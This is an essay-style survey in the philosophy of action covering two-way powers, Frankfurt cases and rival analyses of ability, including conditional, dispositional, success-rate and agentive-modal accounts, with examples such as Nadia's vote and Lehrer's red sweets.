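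The doctor's options also differ from Nadia's, because healing and poisoning are both actions and a doctor can avoid both, while Nadia must either raise her arm or not raise it. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, calls the first kind of ability a power for contraries and the second a power for contradictories, and argues that Aristotle recognised neither. On Campbell's reading, medical knowledge by itself only enables a doctor to contemplate health or disease, and healing or harming a patient also takes other powers, including desire.

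Much of this dispute is about translation. Maria Alvarez, a modern defender of two-way powers, quotes Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that where acting is "in our power", so is not acting. Campbell replies that the Greek phrase means "up to us" and has no connection with Aristotle's word for a power. Aristotle was arguing that if virtue is up to people, so is vice. His argument only requires that people be the cause of what they fail to do, as a captain who could have steered a ship to safety is the cause of the shipwreck. Steward relies on a line in chapter 5 about what "the animal" desires, which suggests to her that Aristotle had in mind a power that many animals share. But the English translator added the word "animal", and the lines that follow are about people with rational powers.

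Frost, writing in the same issue, also concludes that Aristotle's view of two-way powers has little to do with freedom. Campbell seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. Aristotle was therefore probably not a forerunner of the modern theory, but this doesn't show that the theory is false.

### Kenny, Alvarez and Steward

Analytic philosophers paid little attention to two-way powers for most of the twentieth century. Anthony Kenny was an exception, and *Agency and Two-way Powers* (Alvarez, 2013) builds on his account. For Kenny, something is in a person's power when the person has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Abilities are internal to the person and opportunities are external, but an illness can take away an opportunity even though it is inside the body, because it can stop people from using abilities they still have. On this account, Nadia has a two-way power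 if she has the ability to raise her arm, the ability not to raise it, and an opportunity for each. Not raising it is the second "way", and it counts as something she is able to do.

Alvarez adds that it must be up to Nadia whether she uses the ability when she has the opportunity. Neither hearing the chair's question nor understanding a remark in French meets this condition.

For Alvarez, the second way is refraining, which can be an exercise of agency even though nothing moves. Suppose three other members of the committee leave their arms down. One opposes the motion, one is asleep, and one meant to vote for it but forgot. The first member's stillness shows a decision, unlike the sleeper's. The decision need not be a separate mental event beforehand and may just consist in keeping the arm down. Alvarez thinks it is unclear whether forgetting to do something counts as an exercise of agency.

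Alvarez also argues that a two-way power cannot be a pair of one-way powers. One-way powers must take effect when their conditions hold. If Nadia had a one-way power to raise her arm and another to leave it down, and the conditions for both held, she would have to do both at once.

However, this assumes that the two sets of conditions can hold at the same time. An automatic door has a power to open when someone approaches and a power to close when they have gone, and it never has to do both at once. Nadia could have a similar pair of powers, one that depends on her wanting the motion to pass and one that depends on her wanting it to fail. To rule this out, one would have to show that both options are open to her even when her wants are settled.

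Steward holds that people have two-way powers, which an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, even if every prior condition stays the same, including the agent's reasons, wants and brain state. On her account, if Nadia leaves her arm down, she has simply not used her power to raise it, rather than used it in some negative way. Nadia does not need to decide consciously, and Steward thinks that many quite simple animals have such powers too.

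Every row of the locked gun's table had exactly one outcome. Steward's claim adds a row with two:

| Everything up to this moment | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| The trigger is back, the lock is open and the pistol is in working order | The pistol fires |
| Copper sulphate is in water, under the right conditions | The water dissolves it |
| The chair has called the vote, Nadia's arm is free, and her reasons, wants and brain are in one exact state | Nadia raises her arm, or she does not |

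The third row conflicts with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Steward accepts that they conflict and rejects determinism. Kenny, a compatibilist, thought people could act freely even if determinism were true. Alvarez leaves the matter open.

Steward believes in the third row mainly because she thinks that to act is to settle something. If earlier events had already made it inevitable that Nadia's arm would rise, she would have nothing left to settle when the chair called the vote. Her arm's rising would just happen to her, as a nosebleed does.

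Having two possible outcomes is not enough for a two-way power. A radium atom may or may not emit a particle at noon, and perhaps nothing determines which. Steward once accepted that radium therefore has a two-way power, but now considers this a mistake. She points out that water has the power at noon to dissolve salt at noon, because someone only has to add the salt, whereas nobody can make the radium emit a particle at noon. If it does emit one then, she says, the timing has nothing to do with any power the radium had at that moment.

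Randomness is plausibly not control, but the comparison with water doesn't help Steward much. Nadia passes the test that radium fails, because someone can usually get her to raise her arm at noon by giving her a good reason. This shows that her behaviour depends on her reasons, as compatibilists have always said. It is not evidence that she could have left her arm down with her reasons and everything else the same.

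### Frost's dilemma

Kim Frost raised a more basic problem in a 2019 article, which Steward quotes and answers. Frost takes a two-way power to be one with two opposed kinds of exercise. But every power has different exercises if one distinguishes them finely enough. A person can cry on any day of the week, but nobody concludes that crying is a seven-way power. So Frost asks whether a single description covers both exercises of a supposedly two-way power.

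If Nadia exercises the same power whether she raises her arm or leaves it down, that power is one-way. For example, if deliberately leaving an arm down is a special way of acting, then she acts in both cases. Her power to act is then no more two-way than the power to cry.

If no single description covers both exercises, Nadia seems to have two powers, one to raise her arm and one to leave it down. It might still matter that free agents have both. But these would be two ordinary one-way powers rather than a single extraordinary one, and things that are not free agents can also have combinations of one-way powers. So whether or not a single description covers both exercises, two-way powers do not distinguish free agents from everything else.

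Frost thinks we can solve this problem by rejecting what Frost calls Canonicalism, the assumption that anyone who exercises a power is doing the thing that properly defines it. Medicine is properly a power to heal, but a doctor who poisons a patient is still using medical knowledge, because someone who knows the steps towards health can reverse them. Since the same knowledge explains both results, the doctor does not have two separate powers. The power is not one-way either, because poisoning is not a way of healing.

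This is a neat solution for medicine, but Steward doubts that it covers many other cases. She asks what would correspond to disease in the case of knowing French, chemistry or mathematics. People can use French to insult or to comfort, but an insult in French is not an absence of French. Nadia's case is even harder to explain this way, since she needs no body of theory to leave her arm where it is. Frost may be content with this result, having concluded that Aristotle's two-way powers are not about freedom.

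Steward herself accepts that agency has only one kind of exercise, which is acting. She takes the "two ways" to be ways things might go when someone has both the power and an opportunity to use it. A person who can sing, and has the chance to, may sing or not sing. Not singing does not exercise the power to sing, but singing counts as the person's own action only because they did not have to do it. This also explains why there are exactly two ways, since a person either does a thing or does not.

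Frost foresaw this reply and objected that such a power ought to be called an "active power", Reid's term, but the name matters little. The more serious difficulty is that Steward's powers now differ from one-way powers only in that prior conditions do not necessitate their exercise and the agent settles whether it occurs. Prior conditions do not necessitate what the radium does either, and Steward even allows that radium can settle whether it emits a particle. The difference therefore depends entirely on the outcome being up to Nadia in some sense in which it is not up to the radium, and counting the "ways" does not explain that sense.

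Steward also questions whether a power can be identified by what it is a power to do. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, and a person and a fallen log can both dam a stream. Using the same verb for both doesn't show that they have the same power. Steward does not say whether these are different powers or one power that things can have in two modes.

### Two-way powers made of simpler ones

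In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff accepts that people making a decision think of themselves as having a two-way power and may be unable to do without the idea. But Buckareff denies that two-way powers are basic features of the world, and proposes that they are what the philosopher George Molnar called derivative powers. A complex thing has a derivative power because of the powers of its parts and the way those parts fit together.

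For example, the pistol's capacity to fire comes from the powers of its spring, powder and other parts. On Buckareff's view, Nadia's power to vote either way would also come from simpler powers, none of them two-way. It would still be true that she can raise her arm or leave it down.

This is easier to believe given how varied the results of a one-way power can be. Buckareff points out that a ball's roundness lets it roll on a hard surface and dent a softer one. But a one-way power cannot produce different results in exactly the same conditions. A large enough collection of such powers could respond to tiny differences in what Nadia hears, remembers or wants. To anyone watching, and perhaps to Nadia herself, this would look just like a power to go either way in the same conditions.

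Buckareff has two arguments against irreducible two-way powers. The first is that they make it hard to explain actions by the agent's reasons. Medieval philosophers had a similar debate, which Baron-Schmitt and colleagues illustrate with the apostle Peter. Suppose Peter concludes, out of fear, that denying Christ would be best. Intellectualists held that Peter's choice must follow this judgement. Voluntarists such as John Duns Scotus held that Peter could still choose not to deny Christ, or make no choice at all.

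Buckareff thinks that most modern defenders of two-way powers are voluntarists, whether they realise it or not. If Peter's judgement left both options open to him, it does not seem to explain why he took the one he did. The philosopher E. J. Lowe compared people who demand a deeper explanation to children who don't know when to stop asking "why?". Buckareff understandably finds this unsatisfying.

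*Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* (Steward 2021) gives a better reply, which distinguishes kinds of act from individual acts. Steward's preference for Scotland over the Isle of Wight might determine that she will take her holiday in Scotland but leave open exactly how she does so. Similarly, Nadia's support for the motion might determine that she will vote for it, but not exactly when or how her arm goes up. This allows reasons to explain a great deal. But if her support does determine that she will vote for the motion, only the details of the movement remain open, which is much less than the freedom to raise her arm or leave it down.

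Buckareff's second argument is that irreducible two-way powers lead to substance dualism, the view that minds are at least partly non-physical things. He argues that a power that cannot be reduced to physical powers must be a non-physical property, and that anything with such a property exists partly in a non-physical way. An agent with an irreducible two-way power would therefore not be purely physical.

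The first step seems too quick. Steward suggests that life may have brought new kinds of power into the world, and someone could hold that these powers belong to living bodies without adding anything non-physical to them. Buckareff would reply that a power that goes beyond the powers of a body's parts is non-physical by definition. That may be so, but calling a power "non-physical" in that sense is less alarming. The argument from reasons is more troubling because it concerns something that defenders of two-way powers want to preserve.

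### Can a two-way power be a power to cause something?

Even philosophers who believe in irreducible two-way powers disagree about whether these powers are causal. Alvarez thinks they are, since to raise one's arm is to cause one's arm to rise. Pink (2019) concludes that freedom cannot be the kind of power by which a stone breaks a window or fire melts ice.

Baron-Schmitt and colleagues summarise Pink's argument. When Nadia exercises a two-way power, she determines that her arm rises, although nothing guaranteed that she would do so. Pink calls this contingent determination. A cause can't work this way, because it either determines its effect, as fire does when it melts ice, or leaves the effect undetermined, as when it only makes an outcome more likely. Pink concludes that if Nadia neither has to raise her arm nor leaves the matter to chance, her power is not causal.

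In the same 2026 issue, Vanessa Carr argues that contingent determination is impossible for any power, causal or not, because determining an outcome means ruling out the alternatives. If Nadia could be exactly as she is without her arm rising, then she has not yet determined that it will rise.

In Carr's solution, the action itself determines the result. If Nadia is raising her arm, her arm must be rising. The rising may be part of the raising, constitute it, or be the same event, but in each case the raising does not cause the rising. This does not imply determinism, because the action does not happen before the result.

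This is consistent, but it seems to avoid the original puzzle. Pink was trying to explain how Nadia could determine whether she raised her arm at all, and it doesn't help to say that raising an arm guarantees that it rises, which everyone can accept. A compatibilist has an easier time, and can say that what Nadia most wanted caused her arm to rise.

### Frankfurt cases

If two-way powers are so hard to make sense of, one might hope that responsibility doesn't require them. Many people think that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. It seems unfair to blame a pedestrian who knocks into someone after a third person jostles them. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that the general principle is false, using a kind of example that now bears his name. Steward discusses a version based on one by John Martin Fischer:

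1. Jones has to vote for either Clinton or Bush in a US election.
2. Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton, and has a way of controlling what happens in Jones's brain.
3. Black knows that Jones always blushes when he is about to consider voting for Bush. If Black sees a blush, he will make Jones decide to vote for Clinton and stick to that decision until he has cast his vote.
4. Jones never blushes. He votes for Clinton of his own free will, and Black does nothing.

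Jones could not have avoided voting for Clinton. He still seems responsible for his vote, because Black played no part in it.

One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have blushed. Fischer calls this a mere flicker of freedom and doubts that it could explain why Jones is responsible. Jones can't blush at will, and blushing would only have led Black to take over. Derk Pereboom similarly argues that a relevant alternative would have to be something Jones could have done to avoid blame.

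Steward is sympathetic to Frankfurt's view that it can be fair to blame people who had no alternative. But she argues, without relying on the blush, that Jones's vote was an action of his only if he could have not performed it, and that Black's presence does not take this possibility away. If Black had intervened, Jones's body would have gone through the motions of voting, but Jones would not have exercised his agency.

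Steward's 2020 article has a more violent version, in which Jones kills Smith with an axe while Black stands ready to make him do it. If Black had taken over, Steward says, Jones would have been Black's instrument, as the axe would have been if Black had used it himself. Jones would have had no control over his own acts. So he could not have avoided being a cause of Smith's death in the sense that an axe can be one, but he could have avoided exercising his own agency to kill Smith.

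Alvarez likewise argues that someone who stimulates a man's brain so that his finger moves and a gun fires has not made him fire the gun. In an example from John Locke, a man wakes up in a room with someone he longs to see and happily stays, not knowing that the door is locked. Alvarez argues that he could not have left, but he could have chosen to leave and tried the door, so choosing to stay was still up to him.

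These replies are convincing about fingers and doors, but less so about decisions. In Fischer's version, Black makes Jones *decide* to vote for Clinton. Alvarez objects that it begs the question to assume that anyone could produce a decision by stimulating a brain. A defender of Frankfurt can answer that assuming nobody could do so also begs the question. Alvarez also concedes that cases in which something blocks the alternatives need a different treatment.

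Even if Steward's reply succeeds, it shows only that responsibility requires whatever agency requires. A compatibilist can accept that Jones need not have voted as he did, and take this to mean that he would have acted differently if he had seen a reason to. Responsibility requires a two-way power in Steward's sense only if agency does, and whether agency does was already in dispute.

### Does Steward ask too much of people?

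Compatibilists object that no one needs alternatives of the kind Steward describes. Suppose that Nadia has thought carefully about the motion, supports it and sees no reason to vote against it. Steward requires that Nadia might still have left her arm down in exactly this state of mind. If she had, she would have failed, for no reason, to vote for something she supported. This looks more like a lapse than extra control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell's recent defence of free will, argues that an open future can't make what agents do any more up to them.

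People also seem to mean something less demanding when they say that someone could have done otherwise. If a colleague tells Nadia that she could have voted against the motion, the colleague means that she was awake, knew how the vote worked and had nothing stopping her, not that she might have voted differently with every particle in the same place. David Hume, whom Steward quotes, thought that liberty could only mean that if we choose to rest, we may, and if we choose to move, we may. This formula makes the choice look rather like an inner trigger.

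Alvarez rejects conditional accounts of this kind. If Nadia needs some other desire to be able to leave her arm down, and she cannot control whether she has it, then her power is really one-way. But Alvarez thinks a compatibilist could avoid the problem by distinguishing what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. Nadia might have both the ability and the opportunity to leave her arm down, even if physics determined that she would not.

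Alvarez illustrates the difference between lacking a power and lacking a motive with a mother who runs into a burning house to save her children. The mother would surely have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in would make the children more likely to die. Alvarez concludes that the mother had the ability to refrain all along and lacked only a motive, even though she may seem unable to stop herself. This is a good reason to say that what the mother did was up to her. However, the argument relies on what she would have done if she had believed something different, and a compatibilist can accept all of it.

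Steward could reply that the objection misunderstands why the alternatives matter, since in her view nobody would be doing anything without them. If the state of the world before Nadia's birth guaranteed that she would raise her arm, it is hard to see what she settled at the meeting. The reply is powerful, but "guaranteed" does not mean "guaranteed whatever she did". Even in a deterministic world, her arm might have risen only because she thought about the motion and came to support it.

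The argument would also imply that determinism is false, since it holds that action requires an open future, and people obviously act. Philosophers could then settle a question about the physical world just by thinking about people raising their hands to vote. Alvarez notes that many would find this untenable. An experiment cannot decide the matter either, because nobody can return Nadia to exactly the same state and repeat the vote.

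We therefore do not know whether any human action belongs in a row with two outcomes. If none does, people fail Steward's test just as pistols do. Nadia's vote would still obviously differ from an accidental discharge, but the difference would have to lie in what leads up to the outcome, such as her understanding of the question and her ability to change her mind.

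## A person whose aversion stops them taking a sweet

Even without an open future, Nadia's vote has a cause that an accidental discharge lacks, because her arm goes up when she chooses to raise it. Perhaps that is the only difference, and her choice triggers her vote just as the movement of a pistol's trigger makes it fire. "At will" would then just mean that the trigger is inside a person. Vetter sets out this view in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* before criticising it. An irritable person gets angry because someone provokes them, and has no say in it, whereas a person uses an ability because they choose, try or intend to.

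The idea goes back to Hume's formula, on which liberty means resting or moving as we choose. Hume thought that everyone has this liberty except prisoners in chains, and that the long dispute about liberty and necessity was therefore "merely verbal". In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore restated the formula as a claim about what someone would have done if they had chosen to. Later writers wanted to cover every ability, and Kittle explains that most of them replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do many things without choosing first. The result is the conditional analysis of ability:

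*Nadia is able to raise her arm if and only if she would raise it if she tried to.*

The formula for the pistol is the same, except that firing replaces raising an arm and the trigger's movement replaces trying.

Neither formula requires an open future. A pistol that nobody will ever fire may still be able to meet the condition that it would fire if someone pulled the trigger. Similarly, Nadia might have left her arm down if she had tried, even if the past made it inevitable that she would not try. Compatibilists like the analysis for this reason. It also gives the right answer for most of what people can and cannot do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities points out that anyone who rejects it should explain why it comes so close to being right.

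### The red sweets

In 1968 the American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets with small red sugar balls in it. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His hand works normally, and he would take a red one if he chose to. But the aversion stops him from choosing to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". Later writers call the man in the example Larry.

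To apply the conditional analysis to Larry, we imagine a situation as much like the real one as possible, except that he tries to take a red sweet. Because his aversion prevents him from trying, he doesn't have it in the imagined situation, and he takes the sweet easily. The analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one. It is wrong about this case because imagining that he tries removes the aversion that makes him unable to.

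Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss a similar case in which Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. She would have to be awake to try, and if she tried, her arm would go up. Neither example depends on whether determinism is true, so both sides of the free will debate have to deal with them.

One response is to doubt that Larry would take the sweet if he tried. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, are not completely convinced he would, since he has a phobia. He might reach for the bowl and freeze. This is a reasonable doubt about some phobias, but it doesn't help with Betty. Another response is that the analysis covers only physical ability, which Larry has. But people ordinarily count someone with a severe phobia as unable to do certain things, and a theory of doing things at will should cover the will as well as physical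 ability.

The analysis can also fail in the opposite direction, by denying an ability that someone has. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that the golfer would have sunk the putt by trying, yet a good golfer is surely able to sink an easy putt. A defender can answer that the golfer had the general ability but lacked the specific ability on that occasion. Vetter and Jaster show that this concedes a lot, because it implies that nobody could ever fail at something they had the specific ability to do. If someone tries to pick up a coin and it slips, for example, the defender has to say that they were not able to pick it up just then.

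### Can a gun be unable to try?

Suppose someone welds a pistol's trigger in place. If the trigger did move fully back, the weld would have to be gone, and the pistol would fire. This case has the same form as Larry's, but the conclusion seems different. The parts that do the firing are unchanged, as with the safety catch, so we would naturally say that the pistol is still disposed to fire when its trigger moves back, even though the trigger can't move.

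The philosopher Michael Fara would disagree. He holds that a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Randolph Clarke, another philosopher, objected that by that reasoning salt would stop being soluble when sealed in an unbreakable container. His objection seems right, since sealing the container doesn't change the salt.

So blocking the trigger leaves a thing's disposition intact, but blocking Larry's attempts takes away his ability. Vetter and Jaster explain this difference in terms of inputs and outputs. A disposition needs only a mechanism that would lead from an input to an output, even if no input ever arrives. But in at least one important sense of "ability", a person must also be able to supply the input. The pistol never supplies its own input, so the weld reduces a user's control of a tool, whereas the aversion reduces Larry's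 control of his own acts.

The way people talk about machines supports this. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, considers the sentence "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds." If there is a 30% chance that the cord will snap under that load, people give the sentence a 70% chance of being true, which is the chance that the elevator will carry the load if someone tries to use it that way. The conditional analysis fits the sentence well, but the person trying is a user the sentence doesn't mention. "This pistol can fire underwater" presumably works in the same way.

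Someone who thinks "at will" names a special trigger can accept all this, because they already hold that the trigger is inside the person. But they then need to explain what makes a person able to pull it.

### Wanting instead of trying

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, thought the mistake was to use a verb of action in the "if" part of the formula. Trying is an action, so one can always ask whether someone is able to try. Davidson proposed instead that a person can do something intentionally if they do it whenever their desires and beliefs make it reasonable.

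Davidson's formula gives the right result for some phobias. Suppose a woman wants to touch a friend's harmless spider and knows how, but can't bring herself to. She has the right desire and beliefs but doesn't act on them, so by the formula she is unable to touch it. The formula gives the wrong result for Larry if his aversion prevents him from wanting a red sweet. He would take one if he wanted it, so by the formula he is able to.

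Kittle argues that defining ability in terms of trying causes a deeper problem than using other verbs would. To try to do something is to do whatever one thinks is needed, in the hope that circumstances allow it to succeed. Trying is therefore just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds, rather than a special act that comes before the others. Asking whether Larry is able to try then amounts to asking whether he is able to act, which the analysis was supposed to explain. A formula based on choosing can avoid this circularity more easily, because choosing is only one kind of act. Its defenders can admit that the ability to choose needs a separate account, which makes their formula incomplete but not circular.

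Roderick Chisholm, who had raised a problem like Lehrer's, tried adding a second condition, that nothing causes the person not to try. Larry doesn't meet it, because his aversion causes him not to try. Kittle replies with the example of Kasumi, who lives in a world where not everything is determined. At one o'clock she is deciding between a bike ride and a novel. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to say she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered. If she got the call, she could claim the prize by confirming a few details, but no call comes. Nothing had ruled out the call, so nothing had ruled out her trying to claim the car at 1:06. But it was hardly in her power to claim a prize she had never heard of. The open future did not give her that ability, which is a reason to be cautious about using openness to explain what is up to people.

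### Abilities as dispositions

The simple formula for fragility also fails, for example when packing protects a glass. The New Dispositionalists conclude that the conditional analysis of ability went wrong because conditionals are a poor way to explain any power, and that abilities may be dispositions after all. Fara's version is:

*Someone has the ability to do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if they have the disposition to do it when, in those circumstances, they try to.*

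Kadri Vihvelin's version adapts Lewis's repair. Roughly, a person is able to do something if some internal property of theirs, kept for long enough, would cause the act together with their trying or choosing to do it.

Both versions handle Austin's golfer better than the simple formula does. A gust of wind that carries the ball away masks the golfer's ability without removing it. Similarly, people don't lose the ability to do a handstand when they step onto a rocking boat.

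Lewis's repair, however, seems to imply that soft-boiled eggs are disposed to bounce when dropped, although in fact they splatter. This is because a soft-boiled egg would bounce if it fell on the floor and kept its mass and shape. Clarke thinks Vihvelin's later account of dispositions has the same consequence (*Free Will and Abilities to Act*).

Larry's case is harder to deal with than the golfer's. On the New Dispositionalists' behalf, Vetter compares him to a dead wire that would become live the instant anything touched it. The wire is not disposed to conduct electricity when touched, even though it would do so. The comparison is imperfect because trying to take a sweet would not cure Larry's aversion in the way that touching the wire makes it live. The aversion would have to be gone before he could try.

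Vihvelin also answers that an ability may be a bundle of several dispositions. Suppose Betty's coma only prevents her from trying to move her arm and leaves the mechanism for moving it intact. She still has one of the relevant dispositions, but she may lack others, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires and beliefs. Vihvelin thinks this explains why people might say either that Betty can't raise her arm or that she could raise it but can't try.

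Vetter and Jaster reply by imagining a coma that leaves every mental mechanism intact and merely prevents Betty from having any mental states. She would have all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, but nothing would trigger them, so she obviously could not do the sum. One could object that mental states also have triggers outside the mind. If a nurse asks Betty for the answer and she has no thoughts, it seems that some mechanism linking her hearing to her thoughts must be missing or masked. If it is missing, Vihvelin can say the bundle is incomplete, but if it is only masked, the original problem remains, because Betty has every disposition in the bundle and still can't do the sum.

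The theory also has a gap. Clarke and Reed point out in *Free Will and Agential Powers* that Fara gives no account of the ability to try. Vihvelin's original article said that the ability to choose for reasons was a bundle of dispositions, but it did not analyse those dispositions. The gap matters here because Larry lacks exactly the ability to choose or try.

### Having a capacity and having a say

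Clarke's best-known objection applies even if abilities are dispositions. Suppose something would stop me from acting if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. I may still have the capacity to act, but Clarke says "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". If abilities are supposed to explain what is up to people, the New Dispositionalists have not given a theory of abilities.

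They can reply that they are analysing general ability, which survives when something blocks its use. The reply is correct, but it leaves their account much weaker, because Ben, the swimmer in the chair, also kept his general ability and nobody blames him. In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) reached many of the same conclusions as Clarke without having read Clarke's article. Vetter and Jaster report that both critics find the dispositional account plausible at best for general abilities, whereas free will may require a specific ability to act otherwise.

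In later work, Vihvelin tries to close this gap. She says people have free will when they have the right internal abilities and their circumstances give them the means to use those abilities, with nothing in the way. Her account gives the right answer for Larry, because it allows that a pathological fear, like broken bones, can remove an internal ability. Clarke agrees that determinism does not turn everyone into an addict or leave them paralysed, but thinks incompatibilists never needed to claim that it did. They object that if the past fixes everything, it is never up to people which of their intact abilities they use.

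The two sides reach a stalemate over the phrase "up to you", which has undemanding uses, as Clarke and Reed acknowledge. A father can tell his daughter that it is up to her whether she tidies her room or stays at home, and this may be true whether or not anyone has free will. A compatibilist can say that people never mean more than this, and that a choice is up to someone when it depends on their reasons and nothing blocks it. Clarke has shown that having a disposition is not enough for this. A pistol with its safety catch on keeps its capacity to fire, and switching the catch off doesn't make firing up to the pistol. But Clarke has not shown that a two-way power is needed.

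### Is trying the right trigger?

Vetter doubts that abilities are dispositions, for reasons unrelated to free will. If a glass shatters because a soprano sings at it, it has not manifested its disposition to break *when struck*. By the same reasoning, someone who absent-mindedly scratches their nose has not manifested a disposition to scratch it *when they try to*, because they did not try. Yet scratching one's nose takes a good deal of coordination and seems to be a clear use of an ability. Similarly, a cyclist who skids on a wet road makes many small movements to stay upright, with no time to choose or even intend each one.

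Some abilities are hard to exercise by trying. Vetter and Jaster mention artists who get nowhere for months and then have an idea over lunch. Other abilities can be exercised by trying, but the attempt rarely succeeds. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in record time, although he almost always failed when he tried. Unlike a disposition, an ability apparently doesn't have to show itself fairly reliably under the right conditions. Kenny thought that one performance might be enough to prove the ability to push one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

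Perhaps an ability is a disposition to do something *well* whenever one does it. This fits the way people compare abilities, since they call one pianist *better* able to play than another, whereas they call one glass just more fragile than another. However, the definition is too broad. Bolt can't run 100 metres in under five seconds, but he meets the definition because if he did run that fast, he would have done so successfully. Vetter and Jaster conclude that abilities and dispositions probably have slightly different structures.

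These examples count less against the narrower claim that "at will" means trying triggers the ability. Absent-minded scratching is arguably not done at will, and an artist can sit down to work at will without having ideas at will. Someone could therefore accept that trying does not trigger every ability and still hold the narrower claim, but they would have to explain what Larry is missing.

### Something else to try

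Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan keep the conditional but let the person try something other than the act in question:

*Someone can do a thing if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if they tried to do that action, they would do the thing.*

This solves several puzzles. Most people who try to breathe normally start to breathe oddly, but they can still breathe normally, because they would if they tried to work on something else. Austin's golfer was able to make the shot he missed if aiming slightly to the right would have allowed for the wind.

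An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of achieving the goal, though the details depend on the context. This usually requires some knowledge. Suppose Lizzie is on a plane that is losing height. One of 100 buttons will turn on the autopilot, and the others will ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, Lizzie should not say "I can!" unless she knows which button to press, even though she is able to press every button. Someone who knows the answer could say that Lizzie can do it in a more objective sense, since she only has to press button seven. But the crew need her to be able to do it in the sense that involves knowledge.

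On this account, Larry is unable to take a red sweet because taking one is not practically available to him, meaning that he could not reasonably decide to take one. But as Kittle points out, people can have phobias they don't know about. Larry might calmly decide to take a red sweet and only then discover that he can't even try. His decision would have been reasonable, so the account would wrongly imply that he is able to take one.

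Mandelkern and colleagues could reply that the phobia makes the action unavailable whether or not Larry knows about it. "Available" would then come close to meaning "something he is able to try", which is what needed explaining. They accept that their account may be circular in this way, because they want to clarify what "can" means rather than reduce ability to something else. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, think this circularity is acceptable in a theory of meaning but not in an explanation of what abilities are. They argue that the best recent conditional theories take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as closing one's eyes, which people do directly and not by doing something else.

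### Success rates, darts and cards

Jaster looks at many possible situations instead of one. In a simplified form, her "success view" is that

*someone is able to do a thing if and only if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it.*

A good golfer who misses one putt still counts as having the ability, because most of their attempts at similar putts succeed. The account also allows for degrees of ability, since one player can succeed more often than another. But the success rate that counts as "high enough" has to vary, from very low for Bolt's record to much higher for an easy putt.

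Larry would take the sweet in every situation in which he intended to, so the simplified formula wrongly counts him as able to take it. Jaster adds an "existential requirement" to deal with blocked intentions. If every relevant situation includes Larry's aversion, he doesn't intend to take a red sweet in any of them, and a rule requiring some situations in which he does would count him as unable. This result depends on treating the aversion as fixed while allowing the golfer's wind to vary. That seems right, but the success rate does not explain why.

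Success rates are more useful for two examples that Kenny used to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility. In the logic of possibility, ◇*A* means that *A* is possible. One common rule is

*A → ◇A*

which means that whatever happens is possible. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. If the rule held for ability, the hit would prove that the player was able to hit the bull. Kenny says it was a fluke and proves nothing of the kind.

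Another rule concerns alternatives:

*◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B)*

If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. This rule is hard to deny for possibility, because a card drawn in any possible situation has one colour or the other. But Kenny can pick out a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, even though he can't pick out a red one on request or a black one on request.

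Logicians can avoid the darts example fairly easily, since some standard systems don't include the first rule. The cards are harder to handle because even the weakest standard system includes the rule about alternatives. The logician Mark Brown suggested that an ability involves a set of possible situations rather than just one. The card-picker would then succeed in every situation in the set, picking a red card in some and a black card in others.

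Jaster's formula can yield Kenny's verdict on both examples. The darts player almost never succeeds when he intends to hit the bull. The card-picker always succeeds in picking a card that is red or black but gets red only half the time, which may well not be often enough to count as an ability. The conditional analysis can also yield Kenny's verdict on the cards, because it may be true that the picker would draw a red or black card, but not true that they would draw a red one or true that they would draw a black one. It has trouble with the darts player, because on most theories of conditionals, if he tried and hit the bull, then it is true that he would hit it if he tried.

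### Does ability require control?

In a 2024 article, Mandelkern accepts this last result and argues that the lucky darts player was able to hit the bull on that throw. In earlier work, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan had instead treated a claim of ability as a kind of guarantee that the act is under the person's control.

The new argument relies on judgements about probability. Susie is five and throws darts wildly, hitting the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock is 0.1%. If ability required control, the estimate should be zero, since everyone knows that she has no real control over where her darts land. Similarly, someone who draws a card from a shuffled pack seems to have a 50% chance of being able to draw a red one. Mandelkern concludes that Kenny was right not to say that he could draw a red card,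 but only because he did not know whether it was true.

People who say there is a 0.1% chance that Susie *can* hit the bullseye appear to be judging how likely she would be to succeed if she tried, as the conditional analysis predicts, rather than how likely it is that she *will* hit it. Mandelkern separates the two by supposing that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%.

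The version with practically available actions does less well. Suppose Ann has two full packs and may draw one card from either without looking. If her available actions are drawing from one pack and drawing from the other, the chance that at least one of them would give her a club is

*1/4 + 1/4 − (1/4 × 1/4) = 7/16.*

Hardly anyone would say there is a 7/16 chance that Ann can draw a club. Most would say 1/4, or perhaps that she certainly can, since she only has to pick the right card. Mandelkern suspects the trouble comes from how people reason about conditionals, but admits that it may be a serious problem for the theory.

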